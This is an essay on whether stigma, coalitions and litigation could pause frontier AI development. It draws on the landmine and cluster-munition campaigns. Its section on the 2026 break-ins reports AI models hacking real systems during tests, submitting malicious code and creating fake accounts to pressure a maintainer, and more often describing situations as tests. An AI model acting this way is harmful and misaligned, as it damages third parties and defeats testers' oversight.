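The Mine Ban Treaty defines the mines it bans in one sentence, as those "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It does not cover mines that a soldier sets off by remote control, even if they contain the same explosive. An inspector can tell the two kinds apart by looking at the trigger. An AI model has no comparable part to inspect. Each new model is a large file of numbers, like the one before it, and its skill at finding security flaws is as useful to a thief as to the engineer who repairs them.

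Governments have already cited AI's many beneficial uses in the talks on autonomous weapons. *When stigmatization does not work* (Solovyeva and Hynek, 2023) quotes an American paper from 2018 that mentioned driverless cars and more accurate surgery. In a paper from the same year, China said AI had "greatly advanced human progress" and warned against impeding its development. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots could fairly answer that it didn't oppose driverless cars. Pause campaigners can't dismiss the argument so easily, because they want to stop work that might lead to better medicine.

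### Making one practice shameful

Pause advocates have a partial answer to the objection that general AI is too useful to stigmatise. PauseAI wants companies to stop building more capable systems, but people could keep using existing ones. Societies have stigmatised a single practice within a useful field before. Human cloning became taboo in the 1990s, and many governments banned it while the rest of biotechnology kept growing. Similarly, opponents of blinding lasers did not ask anyone to give up laser surgery.

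Europe rejected GM crops even though nobody could point to a person whom GM maize had maimed, which suggests that a technology can become disreputable without causing a distinctive injury. But shoppers could easily buy something else, and they gained little from GM ingredients because most of the benefit went to farmers and seed companies. People who use AI benefit directly, and most of them would probably welcome a better model next year.

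The objection that AI is general-purpose counts heavily against stigmatising AI as a whole. It counts less against stigmatising one activity, such as training systems more capable than today's, provided people can recognise that activity. This may be harder with AI than with human cloning, because anyone would recognise a cloned baby as something new, while next year's AI model may seem like this year's with fewer mistakes.

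### Two ways to write a ban

Consider two possible laws. One forbids anyone to build superintelligence, which defines the banned thing by its outcome. The other forbids anyone to use more than 10^25 operations to train an AI system, whatever the system turns out to do. (MIRI's draft sets a lower limit, but the principle is the same.)

A company could break the first law without knowing it, because nobody can be sure what a system will be able to do before training it. Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who has worked for technology companies, criticises an even looser version of this approach in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025). Hernandez kept seeing proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people) that defined it as any AI that could lead to human extinction. No court could ever be certain that someone had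 broken such a law, because only the extinction itself would prove it.

Courts routinely apply vague terms such as "reasonable care", and *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (tsvibt, 2024) asks whether a fuzzy definition of AGI would really make a ban unworkable. Hernandez replies that society can recover when a court confuses murder with manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about AGI.

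Hernandez also doubts that the penalties would be strong enough. She expects lawmakers to copy the EU's AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. The Act stops companies from selling or using those systems but not from building them internally, and it relies mainly on fines, which a rich company can treat as a business cost. She compares this with multinationals that pay lawyers to keep their tax bills just inside the law, and thinks they get away with perhaps 80 per cent of what the law was meant to prevent.

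Her remedy is to ban the abilities that come before a catastrophe. Her illustrations are AI that can copy itself, gather resources or systematically deceive people. Companies would face strict liability, so a prosecutor would not have to prove intent or carelessness. This is clearly better than waiting for the disaster. But a company has to train a system before anyone can test whether it can copy itself, so the ban would apply after the system is created and before it is released. People who think the danger starts during training would consider that too late.

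Hernandez offers as a model the thresholds used in nuclear arms control, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. She says treaties ban things above these thresholds, which overstates their role. Inspectors use 8 kilograms as the amount from which someone might make a bomb, and plan their checks around it. A country may hold much more under inspection, and Japan has tonnes. The missile figures come from an export-control arrangement among supplier countries. Officials use these thresholds to decide when to look more closely, and an AI threshold may not be able to do more than that.

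### What a computation limit gets wrong

The second law avoids much of this trouble. A company knows before a training run starts roughly how many operations the run will take, and inspectors can count chips. Hernandez still objects to limits on computation. She calls them a blunt proxy that policymakers will choose because computation is easy to measure, and she expects companies to stay within the limits while defeating their purpose. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules whose wording fails to match their aim, and discusses computation thresholds as an example.

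Suppose a group of hospitals uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train a system on millions of scans. This exceeds the law's limit on training compute, although the system can only read scans. Meanwhile, a company with better methods legally uses 5 × 10^24 operations to train a general system that can write software, run a business and break into computers.

The second kind of error gets worse every year, because better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. A limit on training also doesn't cover later improvements, and developers can often get better results from a finished model by running it longer on a problem or running many copies together.

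Lawmakers could lower the limit to cover more of the dangerous systems, but that would cover more of the harmless ones too. They could also exempt narrow systems such as the hospitals' scanner, but somebody would have to decide what counts as narrow, and the numerical limit was supposed to remove that kind of vagueness.

The 1994 US federal ban on assault weapons shows how this can go wrong. It listed particular models and features and restricted magazines that held more than ten rounds. It left many powerful semi-automatic hunting rifles legal. Lawyers could apply the list, but much of it described how a gun looked rather than how many people someone could kill with it.

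The two definitions also differ as campaign material. The idea of a machine that outwits everyone on Earth can horrify people in a way that the number 10^25 hardly will. Campaigners could use "superintelligence" as the slogan and put the number in the law, much as American gun-control campaigners said "assault weapons" and left magazine sizes to the statute. The ICBL didn't need separate terms for its slogan and its legal definition, because "landmine" was a good slogan and nearly a legal definition already.

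tsvibt suggests some further reasons to settle the details early. A clear proposal might give supporters something concrete to rally around, and give researchers who feel trapped in a race a way to stop together. It might also reduce opposition from people who work on other kinds of AI, since they would know that the ban did not cover them. A stigma needs the same clarity. A scientist who designs drugs with AI is more likely to support condemning a dangerous activity if nobody can confuse it with hers.

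### The technology, the companies and the staff

Campaigners can try to stigmatise AI itself, the companies that develop it, or the people who work for those companies. Each kind of stigma would slow development in a different way, and success with one would not necessarily lead to success with the others.

If enough people were ashamed to use AI, companies would lose customers. Many workers are already hostile to AI, but the people with most influence over the technology are not. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) describes an analysis of employee reviews on Glassdoor. Directors and more senior staff wrote about AI most favourably, and software engineers also leaned positive. Insurance claims adjusters were among the most negative. Merchant thinks power explains the split, since managers decide how to use AI and their staff live with the results. If so, much of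 the resentment is about how employers use AI, and a pause on building more capable systems would not address it.

Stigma against companies works through investors, suppliers and business customers. The campaign against cluster munitions used it with some success. The 2008 convention forbids its members to assist anyone in making the weapons, and campaigners argued that investing in a manufacturer counts as assistance. Petrova reports that 48 financial institutions had comprehensive policies against such investments by 2018. Several manufacturers had also stopped production because it hurt them politically and economically.

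But the campaigners had a treaty to show the banks. Pause campaigners have no such treaty and would have to ask investors to avoid companies whose products are legal and popular. The stigma against cluster munitions has also weakened since then. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2025, and The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?* treats its exit as a further step in the same direction as the departures from the Mine Ban Treaty.

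### Miller's moral backlash

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller made the fullest case for stigma in May 2023, in an essay competition entry about how soon AGI would arrive. He argued that forecasters focused too much on technical difficulty and too little on public anger. If enough people came to see AI as evil, he wrote, their disapproval could slow its development more than very harsh regulation could.

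Miller expected the anger to start with harm from existing systems. Lawyers and accountants who lost their jobs to AI would have the education and free time to organise. Sexual uses of AI would disgust both religious conservatives and feminists, and criminals or terrorists would use AI to kill people. He thought generations of films about murderous machines had already prepared the public to think the worst of AI.

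AI researchers are used to high status, so Miller thought they would be unusually sensitive to losing it in such a backlash. If friends, landlords and possible spouses shunned them, most would move to other well-paid technical work. He expected investors to sell their shares, partly because a large company that owned a small AI laboratory would share its disgrace. Lawyers, banks and cloud-computing firms would refuse the industry's business. Governments could much more easily pass laws and agree treaties against something their citizens already hated, and ordinary people would help enforce those laws by reporting violations.

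AI already carries some stigma. Hostility to data centres grew from a niche local issue in 2025 to a major election issue in 2026, according to Blood in the Machine's *Data centers, AI, and the 2026 elections* (2026). But the anger has been directed mainly at buildings, and AI researchers are not known to be facing stigma such as landlords refusing to rent to them.

One of Miller's own observations also weakens his argument about talent. He points out that researchers in other controversial fields have become thick-skinned, because the people who stayed were those who could bear the hostility. In AI, too, the staff who cared most about other people's moral opinion would leave first, and the companies would keep those who cared least. That might still slow development if enough people left, but if only a few did, it could make the companies less careful without slowing them much.

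He also needs the stigma to be global. If it drove a third of the researchers out of American companies but had no effect in China, the American government might respond by giving those companies more help.

### Condemning the people inside

In 2023 Miller took no position on whether a backlash would be good, but two years later he was urging people to create one. He wrote that the movement should call AI developers evil, including those who do safety work at the same companies. He reasoned that people judge individuals more readily than abstract forces, and that a parent who said a stranger was endangering her children but refused to criticise him would not sound as if she meant it. Once the researchers had been shamed enough, he wrote, the movement should welcome any who left and told the public what they had seen.

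Holly Elmore, the founder and head of PauseAI US, has put a version of this into practice. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher known for his work on existential risk from AI, announced that he was joining Anthropic. He explained at length that he thought companies like it had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore publicly replied with one word, "Sellout", and dismissed his explanation as "grade A cope". In Shapira's interview *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she criticised employees of both companies, several well-known writers on AI risk, and her host.

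The bluntness has a serious argument behind it. A respected critic who takes a job at an AI company makes the company look more responsible, whatever he achieves there, and other people who fear AI may conclude that the work can't be so bad. Miller adds that the safety community had tried friendly persuasion for a decade, and that the companies had only gone faster. Both points are true, but they don't show that insults would have slowed the companies down.

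Shapira asked whether Elmore was alienating people for little benefit. The movement has few allies to spare. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers Elmore criticised, had met Senator Sanders in February 2026 to discuss the danger of superintelligence. The movement's surge of recruits that September followed warnings from current and former Anthropic employees. If campaigners had persuaded everyone with doubts to stay out of the AI companies, fewer insiders could have given warnings.

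One of Miller's intended targets, a researcher who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI, told him in an online discussion that the tactic would not make people like himself more willing to engage. Others had by then brought up Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, and the researcher called the comparison abhorrent. This was a single reaction from someone with an obvious interest, but it is to be expected from someone who believes he is reducing the risk.

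Another participant suggested that campaigners could call the work evil without calling the worker evil, which would leave people room to change their minds gradually. The distinction is sensible, but engineers may not notice it when they hear that their life's work is evil.

The landmine campaign supports this approach more than it supports Miller's. The ICBL condemned a weapon and the governments that kept it, but asked retired generals for help. Norman Schwarzkopf's signature was useful because he had commanded an army that had mines. The campaign against killer robots likewise recruited AI researchers and companies. Solovyeva and Hynek count 247 organisations, including Google DeepMind, and more than 3,000 individuals who had pledged to take no part in making lethal autonomous weapons. Most of them gave up nothing by signing, because they did not make weapons. Many of the same people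 would lose their jobs in a pause, so even polite campaigners would find them harder to recruit.

Stigma could also lead to violence. Miller opposes violence and hoped for just enough stigma to stop the work without anyone getting hurt, but nobody can control stigma that precisely. The firebomb at Sam Altman's house in April 2026 is a good reason to avoid language that treats named people as enemies of humanity, although it does not show that moral criticism causes attacks.

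### Did stigma hurt the killer-robots campaign?

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots attached plenty of stigma to autonomous weapons but did not win a treaty. Solovyeva and Hynek think the stigma was part of the reason. They examined ten years of statements by campaigners, experts, officials and journalists, and concluded that the campaign had made the threat seem so urgent and frightening that opponents found it easy to dismiss.

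The first of the two habits they blame is what they call hybridisation, in which more and more groups join until nobody controls the message. Human Rights Watch defined killer robots as weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, which could include a system that only shoots down missiles. Amnesty International's definition covered only weapons that attack people. Some supporters said the weapons did not exist yet, while others said they were already in use. Supporters also disagreed about whether a killer robot had to contain AI.

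The other habit is grafting. Campaigners linked autonomous weapons to fears about weapons of mass destruction, racial bias and AI that turns on its makers, and newspapers added pictures from *The Terminator*. The campaign tried to stop newspapers from using the pictures. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who supports a ban, said he had asked journalists to drop them and had "failed miserably". The imagery let Christopher Ford, an American official, agree with the public while rejecting the ban. In 2020 he mocked the campaign's association with Skynet, the computer that tries to wipe out humanity in the films, and asked who wouldn't oppose killer robots if that was what campaigners meant by the term.

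Russia complained in 2017 that there were no working examples to discuss. In 2018 China complained that states still lacked an agreed definition and said they should discuss technical characteristics first. Solovyeva and Hynek recommend a calmer debate among experts, aimed at whatever modest limits everyone can accept.

Solovyeva and Hynek's examples show real confusion, and Rosert and Sauer's point that autonomy is a function helps explain it. But the examples do not show that the confusion prevented a treaty. Solovyeva and Hynek chose representative statements and did not test what governments would have done if campaigners had been more careful. States that wanted the weapons had good reason to complain about definitions anyway. Later events also count against their explanation, because Russia and the United States still prevented negotiations on binding rules after governments agreed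 on a definition in 2026.

They are also wrong to count blinding lasers as a success of strong stigma, since the ICRC won that ban mostly through the kind of expert meetings they recommend. But a quiet debate about AI would lack two advantages of the laser debate, which concerned a single clear injury and a weapon that militaries had little demand for.

The warning about imagery does apply to the pause movement, which must contend with the same films. A campaigner who says AI could kill everyone gets attention, but an opponent can reply that his chatbot seems harmless. The campaigner may be right, but listeners can't check a prediction about the future as they can check a chatbot.

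### Praising governments

Campaigners can also win governments over with praise. An essay in Public Seminar describes "naming and shaming" as a preferred tactic of human rights advocates, but scholars have warned that it can backfire when people who feel insulted rally round their government. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that governments' desire to be leaders, rather than shame, set off the bans on mines and cluster munitions, and that campaigners publicly praised the governments that joined early.

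Her appendix counts the states that supported each ban, using the ICBL's own lists for the landmine figures up to 1996.

| Landmines | States | Cluster munitions | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1994 | 4 | September 2006 | 8 |
| October 1995 | 21 | November 2006 | 30 |
| April 1996 | 34 | February 2007 | 46 |
| October 1996 | 50 | May 2007 | 65 |
| June 1997 | 97 | February 2008 | 82 |
| December 1997 | 122 | December 2008 | 94 |

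When Canada decided on 22 April 1996 to host a meeting outside the CCW, 29 states, or 15 per cent of the total, supported an immediate ban on mines. Thirty states supported Norway when it made its offer on cluster munitions. The cascade therefore began at about half the one-third share of states that Finnemore and Sikkink proposed. For AI, this would mean about 29 states instead of 64.

That is less encouraging for the pause movement than it sounds, because the killer-robots campaign found that thirty supporters are not enough if none of them invites the others to negotiate. The counts also don't separate the effect of praise from that of shame, because the ICBL was publishing lists of good and bad governments at the same conferences. Petrova's explanation fits the figures well, but other explanations do too.

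Her most surprising claim is that a norm can spread because great powers oppose it. A middle-sized country gets more credit for leading when the strongest ones refuse to. President Trump's rejection of international AI governance might therefore make championing a limit on AI more attractive to Canada or Norway. But governments are praised mainly for what they sign, and they have already won credit for declarations on AI that require nobody to stop. For praise to be useful, campaigners would have to save it for governments that endorse an actual limit.

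The same method might work on companies. Campaigners could promise public credit to the first laboratory that commits to stopping if its rivals also stop. This would appeal to staff who are proud of their employer's reputation for safety, and campaigners would not have to call them evil.

### The break-ins of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the movement had forecasts but no incidents that ordinary people would recognise as a machine out of control. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed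 that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

The UK AI Security Institute reported another case in October. During a test, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

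These incidents are much better campaign material than a thought experiment because they happened, the developers admitted them, and anyone can understand a break-in. But nobody was maimed. The institute said its case had caused no harm, and most of the victims elsewhere were organisations. Landmine survivors could meet foreign ministers in person, whereas the evidence of a break-in is a computer log.

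Cluster munitions may offer a closer parallel than mines. Some governments wanted to ban only old, unreliable types and keep modern ones, which manufacturers said failed to explode just 1 or 2 per cent of the time. Israel had used these modern bomblets in Lebanon in 2006, and a report the following year found that close to 10 per cent lay unexploded on the ground. Petrova credits the report with ending the argument for a technical solution. The report mattered because it contradicted the manufacturers' central claim about safety. The break-ins similarly undermine the claim that companies can keep their models contained during tests.

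The parallel is limited because a new AI model may behave better than the last one, whereas a bomblet in a Lebanese field can't become more reliable. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also more often described the situation as a test, so it is hard to know how much their behaviour had improved. Anthropic can still say that it is fixing the problem, and a worried member of the public may be satisfied with better security around tests. To turn the incidents into an argument for a pause, campaigners have to show that the failures will recur, or get more dangerous, as models become more capable.

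Campaigners also depend on the companies for much of the evidence. Anthropic disclosed its four cases itself. If campaigners use every disclosure to call a company evil, its lawyers will have a strong argument for disclosing less next time.

### Signs that stigma is taking hold

The public can dislike AI without stigmatising it, and executives seem to know this. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, technology bosses think they can overcome the public's hatred of AI with feel-good publicity. If companies felt real shame about what they were building, their actions should show it.

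Hiring would probably change first. The leading laboratories would have to pay more than other employers for the same skills, and some candidates would still turn them down, citing moral reasons. High pay alone would be weak evidence of stigma, because companies also pay well for scarce talent. At present, pressure inside the industry seems to discourage workers from speaking up. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns for fear of damaging their reputations. A stigma that helped the pause movement would make staying silent more embarrassing than raising concerns.

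Investment is easier to measure. Researchers could count the banks and pension funds with written policies against investing in companies that train the most capable models, as campaigners did for cluster munitions, and check whether those companies had to pay more to borrow. A fund that sold its shares because it thought they were overpriced would not count as evidence of stigma.

The way companies talk would also be evidence of whether a norm against superintelligence was forming. A company that recognised such a norm would make excuses for breaking it, as the United States did for keeping mines in Korea. AI companies don't seem to feel the need yet, and Meta has a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. If Meta renamed it and insisted that it was building something more modest, that would be a small sign of progress.

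A much stronger sign would be a leading company giving up a profitable training run that no law prohibited, because its staff or customers refused to accept it. But an embarrassed company might instead continue the work in secret. Campaigners against landmines could detect secret use from craters and casualties, whereas a secret training run might leave no trace outside the data centre. Outsiders would then know less about the most capable systems than they do now.

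## Whether a broad coalition can form and hold

PauseAI and its allies are too small to make AI development shameful by themselves. They need help from organisations that ministers and voters already trust. The landmine campaigners had such help from doctors, veterans and the Red Cross. Political scientists disagree about how a new cause wins it.

### Who decides what becomes a cause

Since the early 1990s, campaigners have won bans on several weapons and ignored at least as many comparable ones. Charli Carpenter's *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011) attributes the difference to the choices of the best-connected organisations. In her account, these gatekeepers matter more than governments or the norm entrepreneurs who first raise an issue. Smaller groups tend to wait until Human Rights Watch or the ICRC commits to an issue.

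Human Rights Watch and the ICRC both turned down the subject of killer robots at first as "too science-fiction", and the academics who had raised it got little help from other NGOs. But within a month of Human Rights Watch's November 2012 report on the subject, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, as Carpenter recounts in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. In a Duck of Minerva blog post about her book, Carpenter concludes that people with a new cause have to promote it through hubs like these, and that their chances of success depend partly on social ties.

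Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, give a less flattering explanation. They studied six disarmament campaigns, using interviews, campaigners' career histories and the links between members' websites, and found the same small group of people recurring across them. Mary Wareham, for instance, worked on landmines for a Vietnam veterans' group, later on cluster munitions and small arms for Oxfam, and then on killer robots for Human Rights Watch. Specialists like her have skills and contacts that suit one kind of campaign. When one campaign ends, they look for another like it, whether or not governments are ready. Organisations also hurry to define a new issue before a rival does.

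On this account, Human Rights Watch followed other groups as much as it led them. A planning memo mentioning autonomous weapons had circulated in its offices for months without much urgency. Article 36, a group founded by two veterans of the cluster-munitions campaign, publicly called for a ban in March 2012, and Human Rights Watch started work soon afterwards. On 17 November, seven organisations, including these two, agreed to form a coalition. The report that Carpenter credits came out two days later. The ICRC had been slow over landmines too, endorsing a ban only in February 1994, sixteen months after the ICBL's launch. Until then it had favoured self-destructing mines.

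So gatekeepers are not always the first to take up a cause. But the founders of Article 36 were insiders, and the academics, who were outsiders, had made no progress for years. On either theory, a cause that starts outside the network needs someone inside it. Pause groups could try to persuade the directors of Human Rights Watch or recruit experienced campaigners one at a time. Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign against nuclear weapons, has already signed both of the main statements against superintelligence.

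The timing is bad for a campaign to pause AI, however. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen found that new campaigns tend to start when old ones finish and free their staff. The killer-robots talks will now run through 2027 and 2028, so the people who know best how to win a weapons treaty will be busy with those.

### What the landmine coalition's members brought

The ICBL's founders each supplied something the others lacked. The Vietnam veterans' foundation hired the campaign's coordinator, and its staff could talk to senators and generals without sounding hostile to soldiers. The Mines Advisory Group knew the minefields of Afghanistan and Cambodia firsthand. Physicians for Human Rights could speak about amputations with medical authority. Handicap International fitted survivors with artificial limbs, and Human Rights Watch had researchers and lawyers who could build a legal case from what the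 others saw. The ICRC, which never joined the coalition, had hospital records, and almost any ministry would listen to it.

The movement against superintelligence has some equivalents. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, give it technical authority. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who was once America's most senior military officer, could play the part that Norman Schwarzkopf played for landmines. In 2023, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams, doctors writing in a medical journal called AI a possible threat to humanity's existence and demanded a moratorium. But doctors who warn about superintelligence have no patients of their own to describe, as the surgeons who spoke against mines did.

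Parents are the AI movement's closest equivalent to the landmine survivors. Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide, signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a March 2026 statement of principles. Critics can't dismiss her loss as science fiction. But her case is about how a company designed and sold a chatbot, so a government could respond with strict rules on chatbots for children and still let companies train more capable models.

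### Two statements and their signers

The Future of Life Institute launched the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signers call for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists signers as different as Prince Harry, an adviser to the Pope on AI, the nationalist broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

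They do not all read the sentence the same way. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said experts wanted to ban superintelligence. Stuart Russell, one of those experts, said the proposal was not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Both readings fit the text. A company that believed it had a safe design could sign Russell's version and keep working towards superintelligence.

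Tegmark also said that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The institute's poll had found that only 5 per cent favoured the current unregulated development, which is a different question, and some of the rest may have had no opinion. A better figure from the same poll is that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

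The Pro-Human AI Declaration is much longer. Its drafters wrote it over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans in January 2026, and the institute published it on 4 March. It has 33 principles, according to *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). One repeats the demand about superintelligence almost word for word. Another would rule out AI systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human control, resist being shut down or control weapons of mass destruction. The rest cover subjects such as monopolies, privacy, labels for AI-generated content, chatbots that children become attached to, legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives.

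The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The organisations behind it also include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Progressive Democrats of America, PauseAI and ControlAI. Tegmark called this breadth striking at a time of deep political division, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. The ICBL had no comparable breadth because it never needed American conservatives and trade unionists to agree.

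The length of the list is less impressive because it also includes a river club, a photographer and a firm called Happy Path Apps, and several names appear twice.

### What signing commits anyone to

Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) agree only "with the spirit" of its principles. A teachers' union can therefore sign because of the passages on children without promising any money or time to the issue of superintelligence. One signer, the Project Liberty Institute, added a note that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy.

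The ICBL's core members formed a steering committee, shared a coordinator, and responded jointly to each clause of the draft treaty. The declaration does not set up a joint committee or budget, and it has no treaty text attached, although MIRI and Andrea Miotti of ControlAI have each drafted one. The Future of Life Institute runs the most visible follow-up, an advertising campaign in five American states that could cost up to $8 million. That is a lot of money by PauseAI's standards, but it comes from one organisation, and the campaign's slogan, "Protect What's Human", is very vague.

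Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen note that coalitions with hundreds of members usually depend on a few specialists who work closely together, while the rest do little more than add their names. They found low engagement even at the centre of the killer-robots campaign. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom sat on the campaign's steering committee and had more connections than any other member, yet in June 2017 its disarmament website mentioned "nuclear ban negotiations" 228 times and "killer robots" 28 times. A pause coalition could manage with many passive members if it had a committed core, but so far its core is mostly groups that already worked on AI risk.

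There are small signs of a real exchange between the groups. In 2026 forty organisations, led by the AFL-CIO's technology institute and three others, asked Congress to put workers at the centre of any AI law. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter was sent. By signing, it supported a partner's demand instead of seeking support for its own.

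### The humanitarian organisations

Human Rights Watch, the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots are not known to have backed a pause on general AI. Neither they nor Amnesty International are on the declaration's list. It is unclear whether anyone asked them, so their absence should not count as a refusal. Their leaders are not known to have explained it.

Rights groups' statements on AI give some idea of their priorities. In October 2023 Human Rights Watch joined 86 organisations in a letter urging Congress to focus on AI's current effects, especially on marginalised communities (Human Rights Watch's *US: Congress must regulate artificial intelligence to protect rights*, 2023). Human Rights Watch's *Pandora's Box* (2023), an interview with Anna Bacciarelli, who works on technology there, opens with questions about who supplies the data for chatbots and who decides where it comes from.

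Amnesty International was blunter in *Global: Companies must act now* (2023). In May 2023, more than 350 AI professionals, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had signed a sentence comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Amnesty called this a "brutal double irony" because the signatories were building the technology and had the power to make it safe. It wanted them to check their products for harm to human rights, using existing methods.

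Rights groups sometimes call on companies to stop an activity. In a statement on the website of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, campaigners wrote that AI companies must refuse military contracts if they cannot prevent or reduce the risk of serious abuses. Like a treaty on autonomous weapons, this demand would restrict how armed forces use AI but leave companies free to make AI more capable.

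The simplest explanation, though only a guess, is that these organisations work from evidence of harm and from existing law. Their researchers interview victims, and superintelligence has had no victims yet. The ICRC's mandate also comes from the laws of war, which barely cover training a model in peacetime. But Human Rights Watch made an exception in 2012 for autonomous weapons, which had no victims then either. It had once thought that subject too much like science fiction, so it could change its mind again.

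### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think talk of extinction is harmful. Margaret Mitchell, who used to lead ethical AI research at Google, was an author of research cited in the 2023 pause letter. After the letter came out, she said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* also quotes Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter cited too, as saying that AI could make serious problems worse without ever reaching human-level intelligence.

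Amnesty and its allies repeated the charge in a February 2025 *Le Monde* article, *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system*, calling possible existential risks "a distraction" and asking governments to base AI rules on human rights and environmental justice. A politician who has promised to prevent an existential catastrophe can feel excused from dealing with a biased benefits system.

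Pause groups have mostly replied by raising present harms too. When the declaration came out, Anthony Aguirre talked first about systems that had "harmed children and ruined lives", then about lost jobs and the power of a few billionaires. Pause groups could also reply that Amnesty's complaint of hypocrisy was about company executives, and that PauseAI has never built a chatbot. Both sides blame the same companies, and both could support a law requiring those companies to prove their systems safe.

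The reply has won over some critics, but not all. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, signed the declaration as an individual. The institute is not among the signatories. It belongs to a separate coalition of more than 90 labour, consumer, environmental and other groups that a pause movement would badly want as members. That coalition has already written its own "People's AI Action Plan" to oppose President Trump's.

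Adding present harms also changes the message. People who join because they worry about children or jobs may never believe that extinction is likely, and some people in AI think warnings of extinction are exaggerated or even strategic, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The broader message will bring PauseAI more allies, but it will still need to persuade them that rules on today's products are not enough.

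### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits went much further than signing a declaration and asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new AI models. The four were Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The first three had signed the declaration in the spring.

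Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, matters most here. It has spent decades suing companies and government agencies over cars, medicines and other issues. In 2023 its president, Robert Weissman, welcomed President Biden's plans for AI and asked for "more aggressive measures". Three years later the group wanted a judge to halt the work. The Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online, so it also came to the subject through concern about present harms.

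The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people ask a court to stop unlawful business practices. They say the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including AI that repeatedly improves itself and the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. No court had ruled when the suit was filed, and a judge may well be reluctant to stop an entire industry under a law normally used against misleading advertising.

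The plaintiffs also had to show that the companies had harmed them, and they said they had diverted money and staff from other work. This requirement shifts the case's focus towards harm that has already happened. The complaint cites both cyberattacks by AI systems and the executives' own warnings about the future. Public Citizen mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction in the headline of its press release, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

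Even if the suit fails, the four have had to agree on a legal text, a lawyer and a remedy, which brings them closer to the ICBL's way of working than the declaration did. The suit has also changed the position of at least one of them, the Alliance for Secure AI, which said in September that it preferred something more measured than the Sanders–Casar bill and seven weeks later was asking for a freeze. But no union or church joined the suit, although several had signed the declaration.

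### Could job losses bring in the unions?

Unions, unlike any of the plaintiffs, have millions of members who can strike and vote. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred argue that unions could become the main force behind a lasting ban on advanced AI research. They start from a suggestion by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that campaigners might do better to let AI accidents happen and use the alarm to win a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred find this ethically doubtful and unreliable. Companies can explain away a small accident as a glitch, a very large one may come too late, and a deceptive system might cause none until it was too powerful to stop.

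They think job losses would be harder to explain away. If AI quickly replaced workers in many countries at once, the workers would see a common cause and get angry. Unions already have links across borders and could demand that governments freeze AI before it took more jobs. The freeze would also protect people from more dangerous systems, even if the unions had never worried about those.

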